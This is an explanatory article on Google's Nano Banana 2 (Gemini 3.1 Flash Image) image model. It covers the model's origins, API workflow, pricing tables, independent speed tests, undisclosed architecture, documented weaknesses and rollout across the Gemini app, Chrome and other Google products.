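# Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image): Google's February 2026 image model

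## What Nano Banana 2 is and where it came from

Nano Banana 2 is an artificial intelligence model that makes and edits pictures. Google released it on 26 February 2026. Its technical name is Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and it is one of the Gemini models, the family behind Google's Gemini chatbot. Raisinghani (2026) announced it in *Nano Banana 2* on behalf of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and promised the abilities of Nano Banana Pro, an earlier and more expensive model, at much greater speed. The new model began to replace Pro in the Gemini app on the day of its release. Google released an update, Nano Banana 2.1, in October 2026.

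### Drawing with a language model

Nano Banana 2 is a model that generates and edits images. It can create a picture from a written description, called a prompt, or alter an existing picture according to an instruction, such as removing a stain from a shirt. Users can keep refining a picture in conversation. *Nano Banana image generation*, Google's guide for developers, includes an example in which the user asks for an infographic that explains photosynthesis as a recipe from a children's cookbook, then asks for the same graphic in Spanish with nothing else changed.

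Older systems mostly handled language and image generation separately. In the original design of Imagen, Google's dedicated text-to-image system from 2022, a language model only converted the prompt into numbers. A diffusion model then started from random noise and removed it step by step to produce a 64-by-64-pixel image matching those numbers. Further diffusion models enlarged the image to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side. Such a system can produce attractive images with little knowledge of what they show. Fortin, Vernade and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Introducing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, our state-of-the-art image model* that image models in general "lacked a deep, semantic understanding of the real world".

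A multimodal model handles text, images, sound or other kinds of material in one system. The Decoder, a technology news site, described both Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o as "native" multimodal systems, meaning that their makers designed them from the start to take in and produce more than text. In principle, the model that interprets a request also helps produce the image, so what it has learned about plants, street signs or Hindi grammar can shape the result. Google has disclosed little about how Nano Banana 2 turns a request into an image.

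Google has since dropped Imagen. *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, a guide from Firebase, Google's service for app developers, gave 17 August 2026 as the earliest shutdown date and recommended Nano Banana 2 as the replacement for most Imagen models. Imagen could return several images per request, while a Gemini image model returns only one but can include text with it.

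In another example from Google's developer guide, the user asks the model to search for accurate pictures of a resplendent quetzal, a brightly colored bird, and make a wallpaper of it. The model processes the request as tokens, the small units of text and images that it takes in and produces, and by which Google bills developers. It runs an image search and uses the photographs it finds as a guide to the bird's appearance. This is called search grounding, and it can also fetch written facts from the web, such as the forecast for a weather chart. Before producing the final picture, the model goes through a stage called thinking, in which it reasons about the request and may draw up to two interim images to test the composition. A user who wanted the quetzal on her own balcony could add a photograph of the balcony, which Google calls a reference image. Users supply reference images either to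 edit them or to keep a person or object looking the same in a new scene.

### The first Nano Banana

Google opened native image generation to developers in March 2025 with an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash (Kampf and Brichtova, 2025, *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation*). Fortin and colleagues later recalled that developers liked the model's speed and low cost but wanted better images and more control over them.

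The successor's technical name was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Before launch, its developers planned to test it under a codename on LMArena, a public website where people enter a prompt, see the results of two unidentified models and vote for the better one. According to *How Nano Banana got its name* (Marini, 2026), a colleague messaged the product manager Naina Raisinghani about the codename at 2:30 one morning in late July. Friends called her Naina Banana, or Nano because she is short and likes computers, and she combined the two nicknames. The model went up on LMArena in early August. Users admired how it preserved a person's likeness through an edit, and they found the name funny. They spent a few weeks guessing who had made it before Google staff began to drop hints.

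Google officially launched the first Nano Banana on 26 August 2025. Users could place the same character in different settings, merge several photographs into one, or change a single detail with a plain instruction. Google charged developers $30 per million output tokens, and each image took 1,290 tokens, so a picture cost about $0.039. Fortin and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in long text, character consistency and fine factual detail, all of which came up again in later launches.

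Nano Banana spread through trends that users started. One, which began in Thailand, pictured people as toy figurines, and another, in India, showed them in saris. By 4 September, nine days after the launch, Google was reporting more than 200 million edited images and over 10 million first-time Gemini app users, according to *Nano Banana responsible for 10+ million first-time Gemini app users* (Li, 2025). Google's counts do not show how many of the new users stayed. The model's 171-point lead in LMArena's image-editing ranking is a better sign of quality. LMArena converts votes into Elo ratings, and on the usual Elo scale, a 171-point lead means that voters would be expected to prefer Nano Banana to the runner-up about 73% of the time.

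### Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's reply

In November 2025 Google released a larger model, Nano Banana Pro, built on Gemini 3 Pro, then its flagship. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* emphasized useful pictures such as diagrams, recipes and infographics, with facts drawn from Google Search where needed. The model could write legible text in several languages, combine up to 14 images, keep up to five people recognizable and produce images at 2K and 4K resolution, roughly 2,000 and 4,000 pixels a side.

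Nano Banana Pro scored much higher than the first Nano Banana in Google's own tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) reports Elo ratings from human evaluations. For text rendering, Nano Banana Pro scored 1,198, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 1,150 and the first Nano Banana scored 997, so Google moved from well behind OpenAI to ahead of it. For edits with several characters, the gap between Google's two models was wider, at 1,213 to 950.

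OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a leaked memo after Google gained market share with Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro. Bellan (2025) reported in *OpenAI continues on its ‘code red’ warpath with new image generation model* that OpenAI had planned to release its next image model in early January but brought it forward. GPT Image 1.5 came out on 16 December. In *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), OpenAI promised edits that change only what the user asks for, denser and smaller text, and generation up to four times as fast. It also said image input and output would be 20% cheaper than in GPT Image 1. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) recalled in a post of the same title that ChatGPT's image feature had brought in 100 million new users in a single week in March. He thought Nano Banana had since eclipsed it, and Nano Banana Pro even more so.

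By the end of 2025, companies were also competing on the speed and price of their image models, and Google's best model was at a disadvantage on both.

### Why Google wanted a Flash model with Pro features

Google offers Gemini models in tiers. Pro models are larger and more capable, while Flash models answer faster and cost less. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Gemini 3 Flash builds on the reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro and adds adjustable levels of thinking, which let developers trade quality against cost and delay. Nano Banana 2 builds on Gemini 3 Flash, despite the "3.1" in its technical name. It could plausibly have inherited some of Pro's abilities this way, though the shared lineage does not show how much.

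In late 2025, developers using Google's image models had to trade quality against speed and price. In *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, Fortin and Raisinghani advised them to use the first Nano Banana for speed and low cost, and Pro for higher quality at a higher price and with a longer wait. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, listed Pro at $0.134 for an image at 1K or 2K resolution and $0.24 at 4K in *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. Even at the lower price, a Pro image cost more than three times as much as one from the first Nano Banana.

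Free users of the Gemini app could make only a few pictures with Nano Banana Pro before the app returned them to the older model. By the end of November, Google had cut the limit from three images a day to two, citing high demand, according to Engadget's *Google limits free Nano Banana Pro image generation usage*. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the Gemini app had 400 million monthly users in May 2025, 900 million a year later and more than a billion by August 2026.

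The 200 million images that people edited in the first days of Nano Banana would have cost about $8 million at the prices developers paid, and the same number of Pro images would have cost about $27 million. Google's own costs may be far below its list prices, but the ratio suggests why it could not simply give everyone Pro.

Nano Banana 2 cost $0.067 for a 1K image, more than the first Nano Banana but less than Pro. DeepLearning.AI's *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* puts this at about half the price of Pro and roughly 60% below GPT Image 1.5 at its high-quality setting. The article's commercial argument is that people who make advertisements, product pictures or storyboards often need many attempts to get the composition and lighting right, so halving the price doubles the number of attempts a budget allows. A faster model also makes each round of corrections less tedious. The argument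 holds only if the cheaper model needs about as many attempts as the expensive one, so output quality matters even to buyers who care mainly about cost.

### What Google promised at launch

Google's central promise was Pro's "advanced world knowledge, quality and reasoning" at Flash speed. Raisinghani gave no figure for the speed, but *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reports four to six seconds per image, around four times as fast as Pro. Google did not quite claim that the two models were equal. Raisinghani still recommended Pro for high-fidelity work that needs the greatest factual accuracy, and paying subscribers kept access to it for specialized tasks. This suggests that Nano Banana 2 should come close to Pro on most requests but may fall short on the hardest.

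Nano Banana 2 could search the web for pictures and use them as references, while Pro could only look up written information, which Nano Banana 2 could also do. Raisinghani gave the example of a prompt for a Cubist picture of the Clos Lucé museum that included an instruction to find visual references first.

Google also promised accurate, legible text for uses such as greeting cards and marketing mockups, and the ability to translate the words in an image while keeping its design. One sample prompt was for a small wildlife sign in English, followed by an Indian version with all the text in Hindi. For developers, *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) presented a demonstration app that translates an advertisement and adapts its imagery to the new market. It compared the model's text with that of "previous Flash image models", a much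 lower bar than Nano Banana Pro. Google DeepMind's model card for the new release, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), lists six known weaknesses, one of which covers small text, long paragraphs and full pages. The card for Pro lists the same six, so a buyer can't tell from the cards which model fails more often.

Raisinghani wrote that up to five characters would stay recognizable, and up to 14 objects would stay true to the originals, within one project. A sample prompt asked for a six-part story about three fluffy friends building a tree house, with the same clothes and identities throughout but different expressions and camera angles. Google's developer guide gives lower limits for Nano Banana 2 of four character images and ten object images, compared with five and six for Pro. Both sets of figures describe how much a user can put in, and according to the model card, characters in the output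 do not always match the originals.

Google also said that the model would follow complicated instructions more strictly than the first Nano Banana. Users could choose sizes from 512 pixels, a new option meant for quick drafts, up to 4K. Fortin and Alessio described very wide and very tall formats, with the long side up to eight times the short side. Developers could set thinking to minimal, the default, or to high, which Fortin and Alessio said significantly improves both the picture and its match to the prompt. Comparisons with Pro may therefore give different results depending on the thinking level.

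## How the model works, what it costs and what Google discloses

Google's documentation for the Nano Banana 2 API, the paid interface through which developers' programs call the model, is the fullest public account of how the model handles a request. One sample prompt in Google's developer guide asks for a detailed painting of a Timareta butterfly resting on a flower. Suppose a developer sends this prompt with two photographs of a flower from her garden and asks for the butterfly to rest on that flower.

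### From prompt to picture

Her program sends the words and photographs together, along with settings for the picture's size and shape. The model accepts up to 14 reference images in a request. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*, a specification page for business customers, each image takes up 1,120 tokens, so her two photographs use 2,240. A full set of 14 would use 15,680, about 12% of the 131,072 input tokens the API allows. A request can also include PDF files. The stable version, released on 28 May 2026 after the launch preview, also accepts up to about 25 minutes of video, without the sound. A user might turn the video into a poster or a thumbnail.

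The developer guide sets a limit of four character images for Nano Banana 2, which is lower than the five characters in Raisinghani's launch post. However, one of the guide's code samples sends the model photographs of five people for an office group portrait. A developer can evidently supply a fifth person, but the guide's promise of a consistent likeness covers only four. Nano Banana Pro also accepts up to three images as examples of a style, which the guide lists as unavailable for Nano Banana 2.

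The next step is thinking, which the developer can leave at the default level, minimal, or set to high. According to the guide, she cannot switch it off. The model may draw trial images during this step, and the last one is also the finished picture. Her program can request the reasoning and the trial images. Google charges for the thinking text whether or not she views it, but does not charge for the trial images.

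Google's advice on the high setting has varied. Fortin and Alessio recommended it for complex prompts. In a longer guide to its image models, published soon after the launch and summarized in The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models*, Google recommended leaving thinking off (presumably the minimal setting) for most pictures because it mainly adds time and computing cost. It made exceptions for results that make no sense, very complex infographics, and requests that combine image search with spatial reasoning. A butterfly on a flower is a simple composition, so the default should be enough.

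The model returns text with the finished image unless the developer asks for the image alone. A response can contain several images, although Firebase's guide for developers leaving Imagen describes one per request. Google's developer guide shows a sample response on baking macarons, with three finished images placed between the written steps. It also warns that the model won't always produce the number of images a user asks for. Every image carries SynthID, Google's invisible watermark.

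If the developer wants the flower a little larger, she can ask for that in the same conversation, which is how Google recommends refining an image. Each API response includes a "thought signature", an encrypted record of the model's reasoning. Her program must send the signature back unchanged with the next instruction, or the request may fail.

### Looking things up

Neither kind of search runs unless the developer turns it on. Pictures found by ordinary web search do not reach the image generator, so to give the model photographs of the butterfly, the developer has to enable image search, either alone or together with web search. Image search is more useful for this request because a written description leaves out much of the detail in a wing pattern.

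Google said that image search works especially well for particular places, such as churches, bridges and town squares, and for particular species of animals and plants. The Decoder reports that Google's examples were a church in the French town of Voiron and two butterfly species that look different. At the time, the feature worked only through the API, not in the Gemini app.

Image search does not cover people, and the model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025. If someone became famous after that date, web search can supply facts about them but image search can't supply pictures, so the user would have to upload a photograph.

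With a grounded image, the API returns the search queries the model used and the addresses of the pages it drew on. A developer who uses image search must show a link to the page that contains each source image. If the developer also displays the source image, users must be able to reach that page from it in one click. These links credit the photographers' sites and help users check the result. If the model has found the wrong butterfly, for example, the source photograph should reveal the mistake. The links do not guarantee that the generated image follows the photograph accurately.

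### Sizes, shapes and prices

Nano Banana 2 produces a 1K image by default, which is 1,024 pixels a side for a square. The output has the same shape as the picture the user supplies for editing, or is square if there is none. Developers can choose another shape, including the four that Google added with this model: 1:4, 4:1, 1:8 and 8:1. The Decoder mentions web banners, continuously scrolling pages and comic strips as uses. An 8:1 image measures 12,288 by 1,536 pixels at 4K, but at the 512 setting it is only 192 pixels high, which leaves little room for text.

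Google's list price is $60 per million tokens of image output. A 4K image takes 2,520 tokens and costs about 15 cents, while a 1K image takes 1,120 tokens and costs about 6.7 cents. The image's shape doesn't affect the price. Nano Banana Pro costs twice as much per token, but it uses 1,120 tokens for either a 1K or a 2K image and only 2,000 for a 4K image.

| Setting | Square image, in pixels | Tokens, Nano Banana 2 | Price, Nano Banana 2 | Price, Nano Banana Pro |
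|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 × 512 | 747 | $0.045 | Not offered |
| 1K | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,120 | $0.067 | $0.134 |
| 2K | 2,048 × 2,048 | 1,680 | $0.101 | $0.134 |
| 4K | 4,096 × 4,096 | 2,520 | $0.151 | $0.240 |

The common description of Nano Banana 2 as half the price of Pro is therefore true only at 1K. The saving is 25% at 2K and 37% at 4K, so buyers who need large images for print or detailed diagrams have less reason to accept any loss of quality.

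Both models cost half as much through Google's batch service, which can take up to 24 hours to return images and so suits work that isn't urgent, such as a catalog or a set of illustrations. A 2K image from Pro then costs $0.067, the same as an immediate 1K image from Nano Banana 2 and a third less than an immediate 2K one. Nano Banana 2 is still cheaper when both models use the batch service.

Google recommended using the batch service to make dozens of 512-pixel drafts and then enlarging the best. At the listed prices, 24 drafts cost about $0.54, and a final 4K version at the standard rate brings the total to $0.69. Making all 24 images in 4K at the standard rate would cost $3.63. The 512-pixel setting is less of a bargain compared with the first Nano Banana, whose images cost $0.039 each and have four times as many pixels.

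Other charges are small, except for search. Input costs $0.50 per million tokens, so the two garden photographs add about a tenth of a cent. Text and thinking cost $3 per million tokens. At that rate, 1,000 tokens of thinking would add 0.3 cents, and it would take 22,400 to double the price of a 1K image. Google gives no typical token count for either thinking setting. Search is free for the first 5,000 prompts a month across all Gemini 3 models combined, then costs $14 per 1,000 queries. The model may run several queries for one request, and Google charges for each. With one paid query and 1,000 tokens of thinking, the butterfly painting would cost about 8.5 cents at 1K, including 1.4 cents for the search.

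In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user pointed out that Google's AI Studio website listed the model at $0.50 for input and $3 for text output, while the API documentation gave half those amounts. The price list later showed the higher figures. Both sources listed the same price for image tokens, which make up most of the bill, so the error would have barely changed the cost of an ordinary picture.

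Google estimated that Nano Banana 2 has about 95% of Pro's capabilities, according to The Decoder, and recommended it as the default for most new projects. The 95% figure means little without a list of tasks and a way of scoring them. Google's guide still recommended Pro for highly complex prompts and demanding logic.

### How fast it is

*Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reported that Nano Banana 2 generates an image in four to six seconds and is four times as fast as Pro, but did not describe a test behind these figures. Two companies that use the models have since published timings, and both found a smaller speed advantage.

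In *Benchmarking Nano Banana 2 Lite for Scientific Image Generation*, K-Dense, which makes AI tools for scientists, timed four models on 20 prompts for scientific figures, such as a labeled animal cell and an amplifier circuit. Each model drew every figure three times at 1K. The median time was 11.1 seconds for Nano Banana 2, 19.2 seconds for Pro and 49 seconds for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. K-Dense reached these three models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different companies' models, so the times may include some delay from OpenRouter.

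The second test comes from Magic Hour, a company that sells access to both Google models. *Nano Banana 2 vs Pro*, by its chief executive, Runbo Li, reports 15 pairs of requests made on 21 July 2026. The prompts included a street scene, typography and a labeled diagram, and only the model changed within each pair. Nano Banana 2 averaged 15.5 seconds and Pro 30.8 seconds, and Pro was slower in 14 of the 15 pairs. These times include waiting in Magic Hour's queue, and the program checked for a finished image only every two seconds, so both models were somewhat faster than the figures suggest. Any fixed delay also makes the ratio between the two models' times look smaller than it is.

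Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with four to six seconds. Google later released a smaller model, Nano Banana 2 Lite, which Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* advertised at four seconds and $0.034 per image. K-Dense measured a similar 3.8 seconds for Lite, using Google's own service instead of OpenRouter. If Nano Banana 2 usually took four to six seconds, it would be nearly as fast as the model that Google sells for its speed. It is more realistic to expect 11 to 16 seconds for a 1K image, which is half of Pro's time or slightly more. The speedup is less than fourfold, but it still helps someone making one correction after another.

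Neither test compares the two thinking levels, and there is little evidence on how image size affects speed. Fortin and Alessio said that the 512 setting keeps delays to a minimum. Li's three requests at a similar size, 640 pixels, averaged 17.3 seconds, slightly longer than the 1K images. That result doesn't support Google's claim, but three requests are too few to contradict it.

### What Google has not disclosed

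Google's API documentation describes the model's inputs and outputs, but the company has published almost nothing about how the model generates images. On architecture, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) states only that the model builds on Gemini 3 Flash. For more on the architecture and for training data, it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

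Gemini 3 Flash accepts images as input, but its model card lists text as its only output. Google must have added something or trained the model further to make it generate images. Neither the Nano Banana 2 card nor the Gemini 3 Flash card explains what Google did.

*Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* describes the underlying model as a mixture-of-experts transformer, a version of the standard language-model design in which only some parts of the network process each token. The article lists the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data and methods, and the "rendering model" as undisclosed. The rendering model turns the language model's output into pixels. It could be a diffusion model, as in Imagen, or something quite different.

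The token counts give a small clue to how the model works. Each step up in size quadruples the pixels but multiplies the tokens by only 1.5, so a 4K image has 16 times as many pixels as a 1K image but uses 2.25 times as many tokens. The model may plan the picture in a fairly small number of tokens while another component fills in or enlarges the detail. Alternatively, the counts may just be a way of setting prices. The regular steps of 1.5 fit the second explanation well, as does Pro's identical count for 1K and 2K images.

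The missing details make failures harder to explain. When small letters come out blurred, the language model may have planned the text badly, or the renderer may have lost the fine strokes of correctly planned text. More thinking might help in the first case but would do little in the second. An outside tester can compare results from both thinking settings but can't inspect the stage between the plan and the picture.

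The model card names the hardware (Google's own TPU chips) and software that Google used for training. It also reports Elo ratings from human comparisons. Its list of safety measures includes supervised fine-tuning (learning from worked examples) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the card doesn't mention either method elsewhere or explain how Google applied them to images.

### Where the documents disagree

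Google's documents also contradict one another on several specifications. The largest difference is in the context window, which is how much material the model can consider at once. The model card gives up to 1 million tokens, while Google DeepMind's API page and Google Cloud's specifications both give 131,072. The Gemini 3 Flash card also gives 1 million, so Google may have carried the figure over from the base model. The lower number applies to developers because the API enforces its own limits. It is still twice the 65,536 tokens that The Decoder lists for Pro.

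Google gives three different output limits. The original model card lists 4,000 tokens for images, Google DeepMind's web version of the card adds 64,000 for text, and the API allows 32,768 in total. The API's limit would allow 29 images at 1K or 13 at 4K in a single response, with little or no room left for text and thinking. The card's 4,000-token image limit would allow only one 4K image.

The card also describes the model as able to understand audio, but the API does not accept audio input. The API page describes image search as available "with Thinking on or off", which conflicts with the developer guide's statement that thinking is always on. Google's price list includes "Web and Image Search" under Pro, although the guide describes image search as new in Nano Banana 2.

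Some of these differences probably reflect changes between versions, and others look like text copied from another model's page. None of them would stop a developer from using the model. For anyone comparing Nano Banana 2 with a competitor, the API documentation is a more reliable guide to its limits than the model card, because the documentation describes the service that customers receive.

### Known weaknesses

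The model card is more useful on the model's faults. It warns that small letters are often blurry at 1K, the default image size, which makes that size a bad choice for a dense infographic. A 2K version costs 3.4 cents more and may be sharper, though the card does not guarantee it. The developer guide suggests having the model write the text first and then asking for an image containing it, which lets the user correct the wording before the model draws it.

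When editing, the model also occasionally pastes part of the user's picture into the result instead of redrawing it to fit. Users can mark the area to change by drawing on the picture, for example by circling a lamp and writing "remove", but the model may follow such an instruction only partly. The circle and the writing should disappear along with the lamp, yet they can remain in the finished image, a problem the card calls "persistent ink".

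Users can also specify in words which area to edit. In one of the guide's examples, the user asks the model to turn a blue sofa into a brown leather one and leave the rest of the living room unchanged, including the pillows. Google recommends describing important details, such as a face or a logo, at length when asking for an edit, which suggests that the model does not reliably preserve everything the user leaves unmentioned.

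According to the card, the model occasionally confuses left and right and is limited in three-dimensional reasoning, world knowledge and factual accuracy. These are serious limits for diagrams. A picture of the heart with its left and right chambers reversed can look convincing, and a reader who needs the diagram is unlikely to notice the error. Web search can help with facts, especially those more recent than January 2025, but the model may still put a correct fact in the wrong place. The card also lists invented content, slow responses and requests that time out.

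The developer guide recommends 15 languages for best performance, including English, Egyptian Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Ukrainian. It does not specify how much worse the model performs in other languages, or whether the difference comes from understanding prompts or from writing text within images.

In *4K image generation produces repeating tiled background artifacts*, a user of Google's developer forum described repeated patches in backgrounds that should have been plain white. The fault appeared at 4K after the user moved from the preview to the stable version, and the same workflow had not caused it before. Bright areas in the reference image seemed to make it more likely. Neither asking more firmly for a uniform background nor changing the file format reliably helped. The user found the same fault through two services, which suggests that it came from Google's side.

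The user suspected the stage that enlarges or decodes high-resolution images. That would fit with a separate component filling in detail at 4K, but a forum report can't establish the cause. The report also shows that the preview and the stable version may behave differently, though both are called Nano Banana 2. Tests from before 28 May 2026 used the preview, so their results may not apply exactly to the stable version. In its October 2026 developer guide, Google calls Nano Banana 2 the previous generation and recommends Nano Banana 2.1 for all new projects, citing better visual quality, text and consistency over several rounds of editing.

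## The rollout in the Gemini app, Chrome and other Google products

Google began making Nano Banana 2 the standard image model in the Gemini app on 26 February 2026. The app offers three modes: Fast for everyday requests, Thinking for harder problems, and Pro for advanced mathematics and coding. Until then, users selected Pro to generate images with Nano Banana Pro. After the switch, all three modes used Nano Banana 2 to generate images, though Pro still gave users a more capable chat model.

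### The new default in the Gemini app

Paying subscribers kept access to Nano Banana Pro, but they had to generate an image with Nano Banana 2 first. They could then choose "Redo with Pro" from the image's three-dot menu. Raisinghani promised this option to subscribers of Google AI Pro and Google AI Ultra, the two more expensive plans. Google's help page on subscription limits also lists it for Google AI Plus, the cheapest paid plan.

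The daily limits changed too. In January 2026, people without a subscription could make three images a day with Nano Banana Pro and then up to 100 with the first Nano Banana, according to 9to5Google's *The Gemini app has generated 1 billion Nano Banana Pro images*. 9to5Google also reported that month that AI Plus subscribers had the same limits. After the switch, Google's help page allowed 20 images a day with Nano Banana 2 on the free plan, 50 on AI Plus, 100 on AI Pro and 1,000 on AI Ultra. Each paid plan also allowed as many redos with Nano Banana Pro as it did images with Nano Banana 2, while the free plan allowed no redos.

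Free users therefore got a newer model for every picture but at most 20 pictures a day instead of 103, and they lost their three daily images from Pro. AI Plus subscribers gained the most, because their Pro allowance rose from three to 50. Google warned on the same page that image generation was in high demand and that limits might change often, and it reserved the right to cut them first for people without an AI Pro or Ultra plan. A later plans page, Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, lists image generation and editing in the free plan without stating a daily limit. It also gives free users limited access to Nano Banana Pro in Flow, Google's studio for making films and images with AI, so free users lost Pro in the Gemini app but not in every Google product.

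Paying users also got higher resolution, 2K compared with 1K for free users, according to *Introducing Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app* (2026), Google's notice to customers of its Workspace office software. Small letters often come out blurry at 1K, which affects free users who ask for detailed infographics. In the notice, Google also promises consistency for five characters and ten objects in the app, four fewer objects than in Raisinghani's launch post.

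At first, only adults could use Nano Banana 2 in the app. By 31 March, Google had opened image generation to people under 18 but still limited editing to adults. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* defines editing as any change to an existing picture, including a picture Gemini has just made. A 15-year-old who wanted to change only the color of a hat in a generated picture would have to write a new prompt and accept a new picture. Google gave no reason for the distinction, though editing also lets people alter photographs of others, such as classmates.

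Workspace administrators received no separate control over the new model. They could turn off the Gemini app for their organization, but they could not keep the app and choose a different image model.

### How reviewers and subscribers received it

The technology press liked the switch. Android Central's *Nano Banana 2 is now Google's default image generation model* called the model "a big step up" and described its availability as the biggest change, because everyone could now use features that had been mainly for subscribers. The article lists image sizes up to 4K, though free users of the app did not get 4K, and attributes the claims about consistent characters and objects to Google. Such coverage is better evidence of what Google offered than of how well the model worked.

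*Google Rolls Out Pro AI Image Features for Everyone* (2026), from the photography site PetaPixel, reported that Nano Banana Pro had stood out for its realism in November and quoted a content creator's warning from that time: "You will be fooled by an AI photo". The new default gave anyone with a free account access to a model that Google described as photorealistic.

Workalizer's *Gemini Pro Users Frustrated* summarizes a thread on Google's support forum in which a paying subscriber objected to having to make a picture with Nano Banana 2 before using Pro. Subscribers felt that the first picture was often worse than they wanted and wasted part of their paid allowance. They also suspected that "Redo with Pro" merely enlarged or reworked that picture. Google's help page describes the step as regenerating the image, which could mean either that Pro starts again from the prompt or that it works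 from the first picture.

Google lists the two limits separately and sets them at the same number, so a subscriber should be able to redo every picture made in a day, which weakens the complaint about wasted allowance. The delay is a bigger problem. If waits in the app resemble those that K-Dense and Magic Hour measured, having to use Nano Banana 2 first makes a Pro picture take 50% to 60% longer, not counting the time spent finding the menu. This leaves subscribers who always want Pro worse off, but those who are satisfied with the first picture most of the time save time overall, and Google saves the expense of running the larger model.

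According to Workalizer, subscribers also reported in April 2026 that the redo button crashed and returned a text message advising them to try other image services, while Nano Banana 2 often worked normally. In *[URGENT] Ultra Subscriber*, a thread on Google's developer forum, paying users described a wider fault in which both models failed with the message "Something went wrong" for more than 48 hours. Google's older Imagen 4 still worked for them, and moving to a more expensive plan did not help. One user spent over 35 minutes with Google's support staff, who said the problem was on Google's side but could not say when it would end.

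People go to forums when something breaks, so these threads can't show how common the failures were. Workalizer, which sells software for monitoring Workspace use, also gives only a second-hand account of them. The reports do show a weakness in the new arrangement, which is that subscribers have no other way to reach Nano Banana Pro in the app when the redo button fails.

### Search, Flow, Ads and the developer preview

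On launch day, Google also began adding Nano Banana 2 to several other products. In Google Search, it appeared in AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation, and in Lens, which searches from a picture or a phone's camera. People could use it in the Google app and in mobile and desktop browsers. Google also extended image creation in Search to 141 more countries and territories and eight more languages. In Raisinghani's example for AI Mode, the user asks for a pencil sketch of a pufferfish nest with visible strokes and a dusty graphite look.

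Nano Banana 2 became the default image model in Flow, where it uses none of the credits that meter usage. Raisinghani's example for Flow follows a baby kangaroo through four scenes: sailing in a lilac raincoat, sipping coffee in a café, relaxing on a hotel bed and jumping in an inflatable castle. The same hat appears in each scene, first on the boat, then on a stranger's head, then on a coat rack and finally on the kangaroo. Someone planning a film needs this continuity and usually has to make many attempts to get it. Because the still images are free, users can settle the look of a scene before paying to animate it.

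In Google Ads, the model gave advertisers suggestions as they built campaigns. Raisinghani did not say what the suggestions contained or how often advertisers accepted them.

Developers got a preview version, which Google may change or withdraw at short notice. They could use it through the Gemini API, AI Studio (Google's website for trying out models) and Antigravity (its programming tool). Business customers could use it through Vertex AI, part of Google Cloud.

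### Editing pictures in Chrome

Google had already put the first Nano Banana in its Chrome browser. From 28 January 2026, users in the United States could edit pictures in the side panel of Gemini in Chrome, an assistant that can read the open page and answer questions about it.

On 11 March, Google announced that it had built Nano Banana 2 directly into Chrome (D'Silva, 2026, *Expanding Chrome’s AI experiences to India, New Zealand and Canada*). It also brought the assistant to India, New Zealand and Canada and added more than 50 languages, including Hindi, French and Spanish.

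D'Silva's example is furniture shopping. Suppose a woman in Toronto finds a photograph of a living room on a shop's website and wants to see it with a green velvet sofa instead of the gray one. She clicks the Gemini icon at the top right of the Chrome window and types her request in the side panel, asking for the rest of the room to stay the same. Nano Banana 2 takes the photograph from the open page and produces an edited version, leaving the shop's website unchanged. Without the assistant, she would have to save the photograph, open the Gemini app in another tab and upload the file before writing her request.

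She can then ask for a different rug or a smaller table, "mixing and matching" as D'Silva put it, before she buys anything. The assistant can also read several open tabs together, but D'Silva illustrated this with text, such as a table comparing protein powders from different sites. D'Silva doesn't say in her post whether a shopper can take a sofa from one tab and place it in a room from another.

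The picture can help the shopper judge color and style, but it doesn't reliably show whether the sofa will fit. A photograph on a web page rarely contains measurements, and Nano Banana 2 is weak at three-dimensional reasoning, so it may draw a three-meter sofa in a 2.5-meter space. The sofa in the picture may also differ from the one on sale. If the shopper types only "green velvet sofa", the model will generate its own shape for the arms and legs.

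At the March launch, the assistant worked on Windows and Mac computers, on Chromebook Plus laptops and in Chrome on iPhones. People with Android phones could call up Gemini over Chrome by holding the power button, a phone feature that also works with other apps. In *We’re expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K*, the same manager, now credited as Dsilva (2026), announced a UK launch on desktop computers on 14 July, with iPhones and iPads to follow the next month. She again named Nano Banana 2 as the model that transforms images. British users got picture editing in Chrome five and a half months after Americans did.

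Google turned Gemini in Chrome on by default for workplaces, except those that had already disabled it or the Gemini app. According to Google's *Gemini in Chrome expands to more countries and languages* (2026), the rollout began on 10 March and covered every Workspace plan as well as personal accounts. Administrators can switch the feature off for the whole organization, a department or a particular group. This gives them more control in Chrome than they have over the image model in the Gemini app.

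Google has separate eligibility rules for individual users of Gemini in Chrome. In the Gemini app, people with a Google AI plan must be at least 18 in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, compared with 13 in most other countries. Only adults may edit images in the app. If Google applies the same editing rule in Chrome, a teenager with access to the assistant could ask it to summarize the shop's page but could not use it to edit the sofa in the furniture example.

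### Data and hidden instructions in the browser

To change a picture on a web page in Chrome, Google's model has to receive that picture, and the page may be private, such as a company's internal report or a patient's record. The product manager did not explain in her two announcements how long Google keeps such pictures or whether it trains models on them. Google refers Workspace administrators to its terms of service and a privacy guide. According to the July announcement, Gemini in Chrome can also remember context from earlier conversations and use it to tailor later answers. An employee therefore has reason to check the organization's settings before editing a confidential picture.

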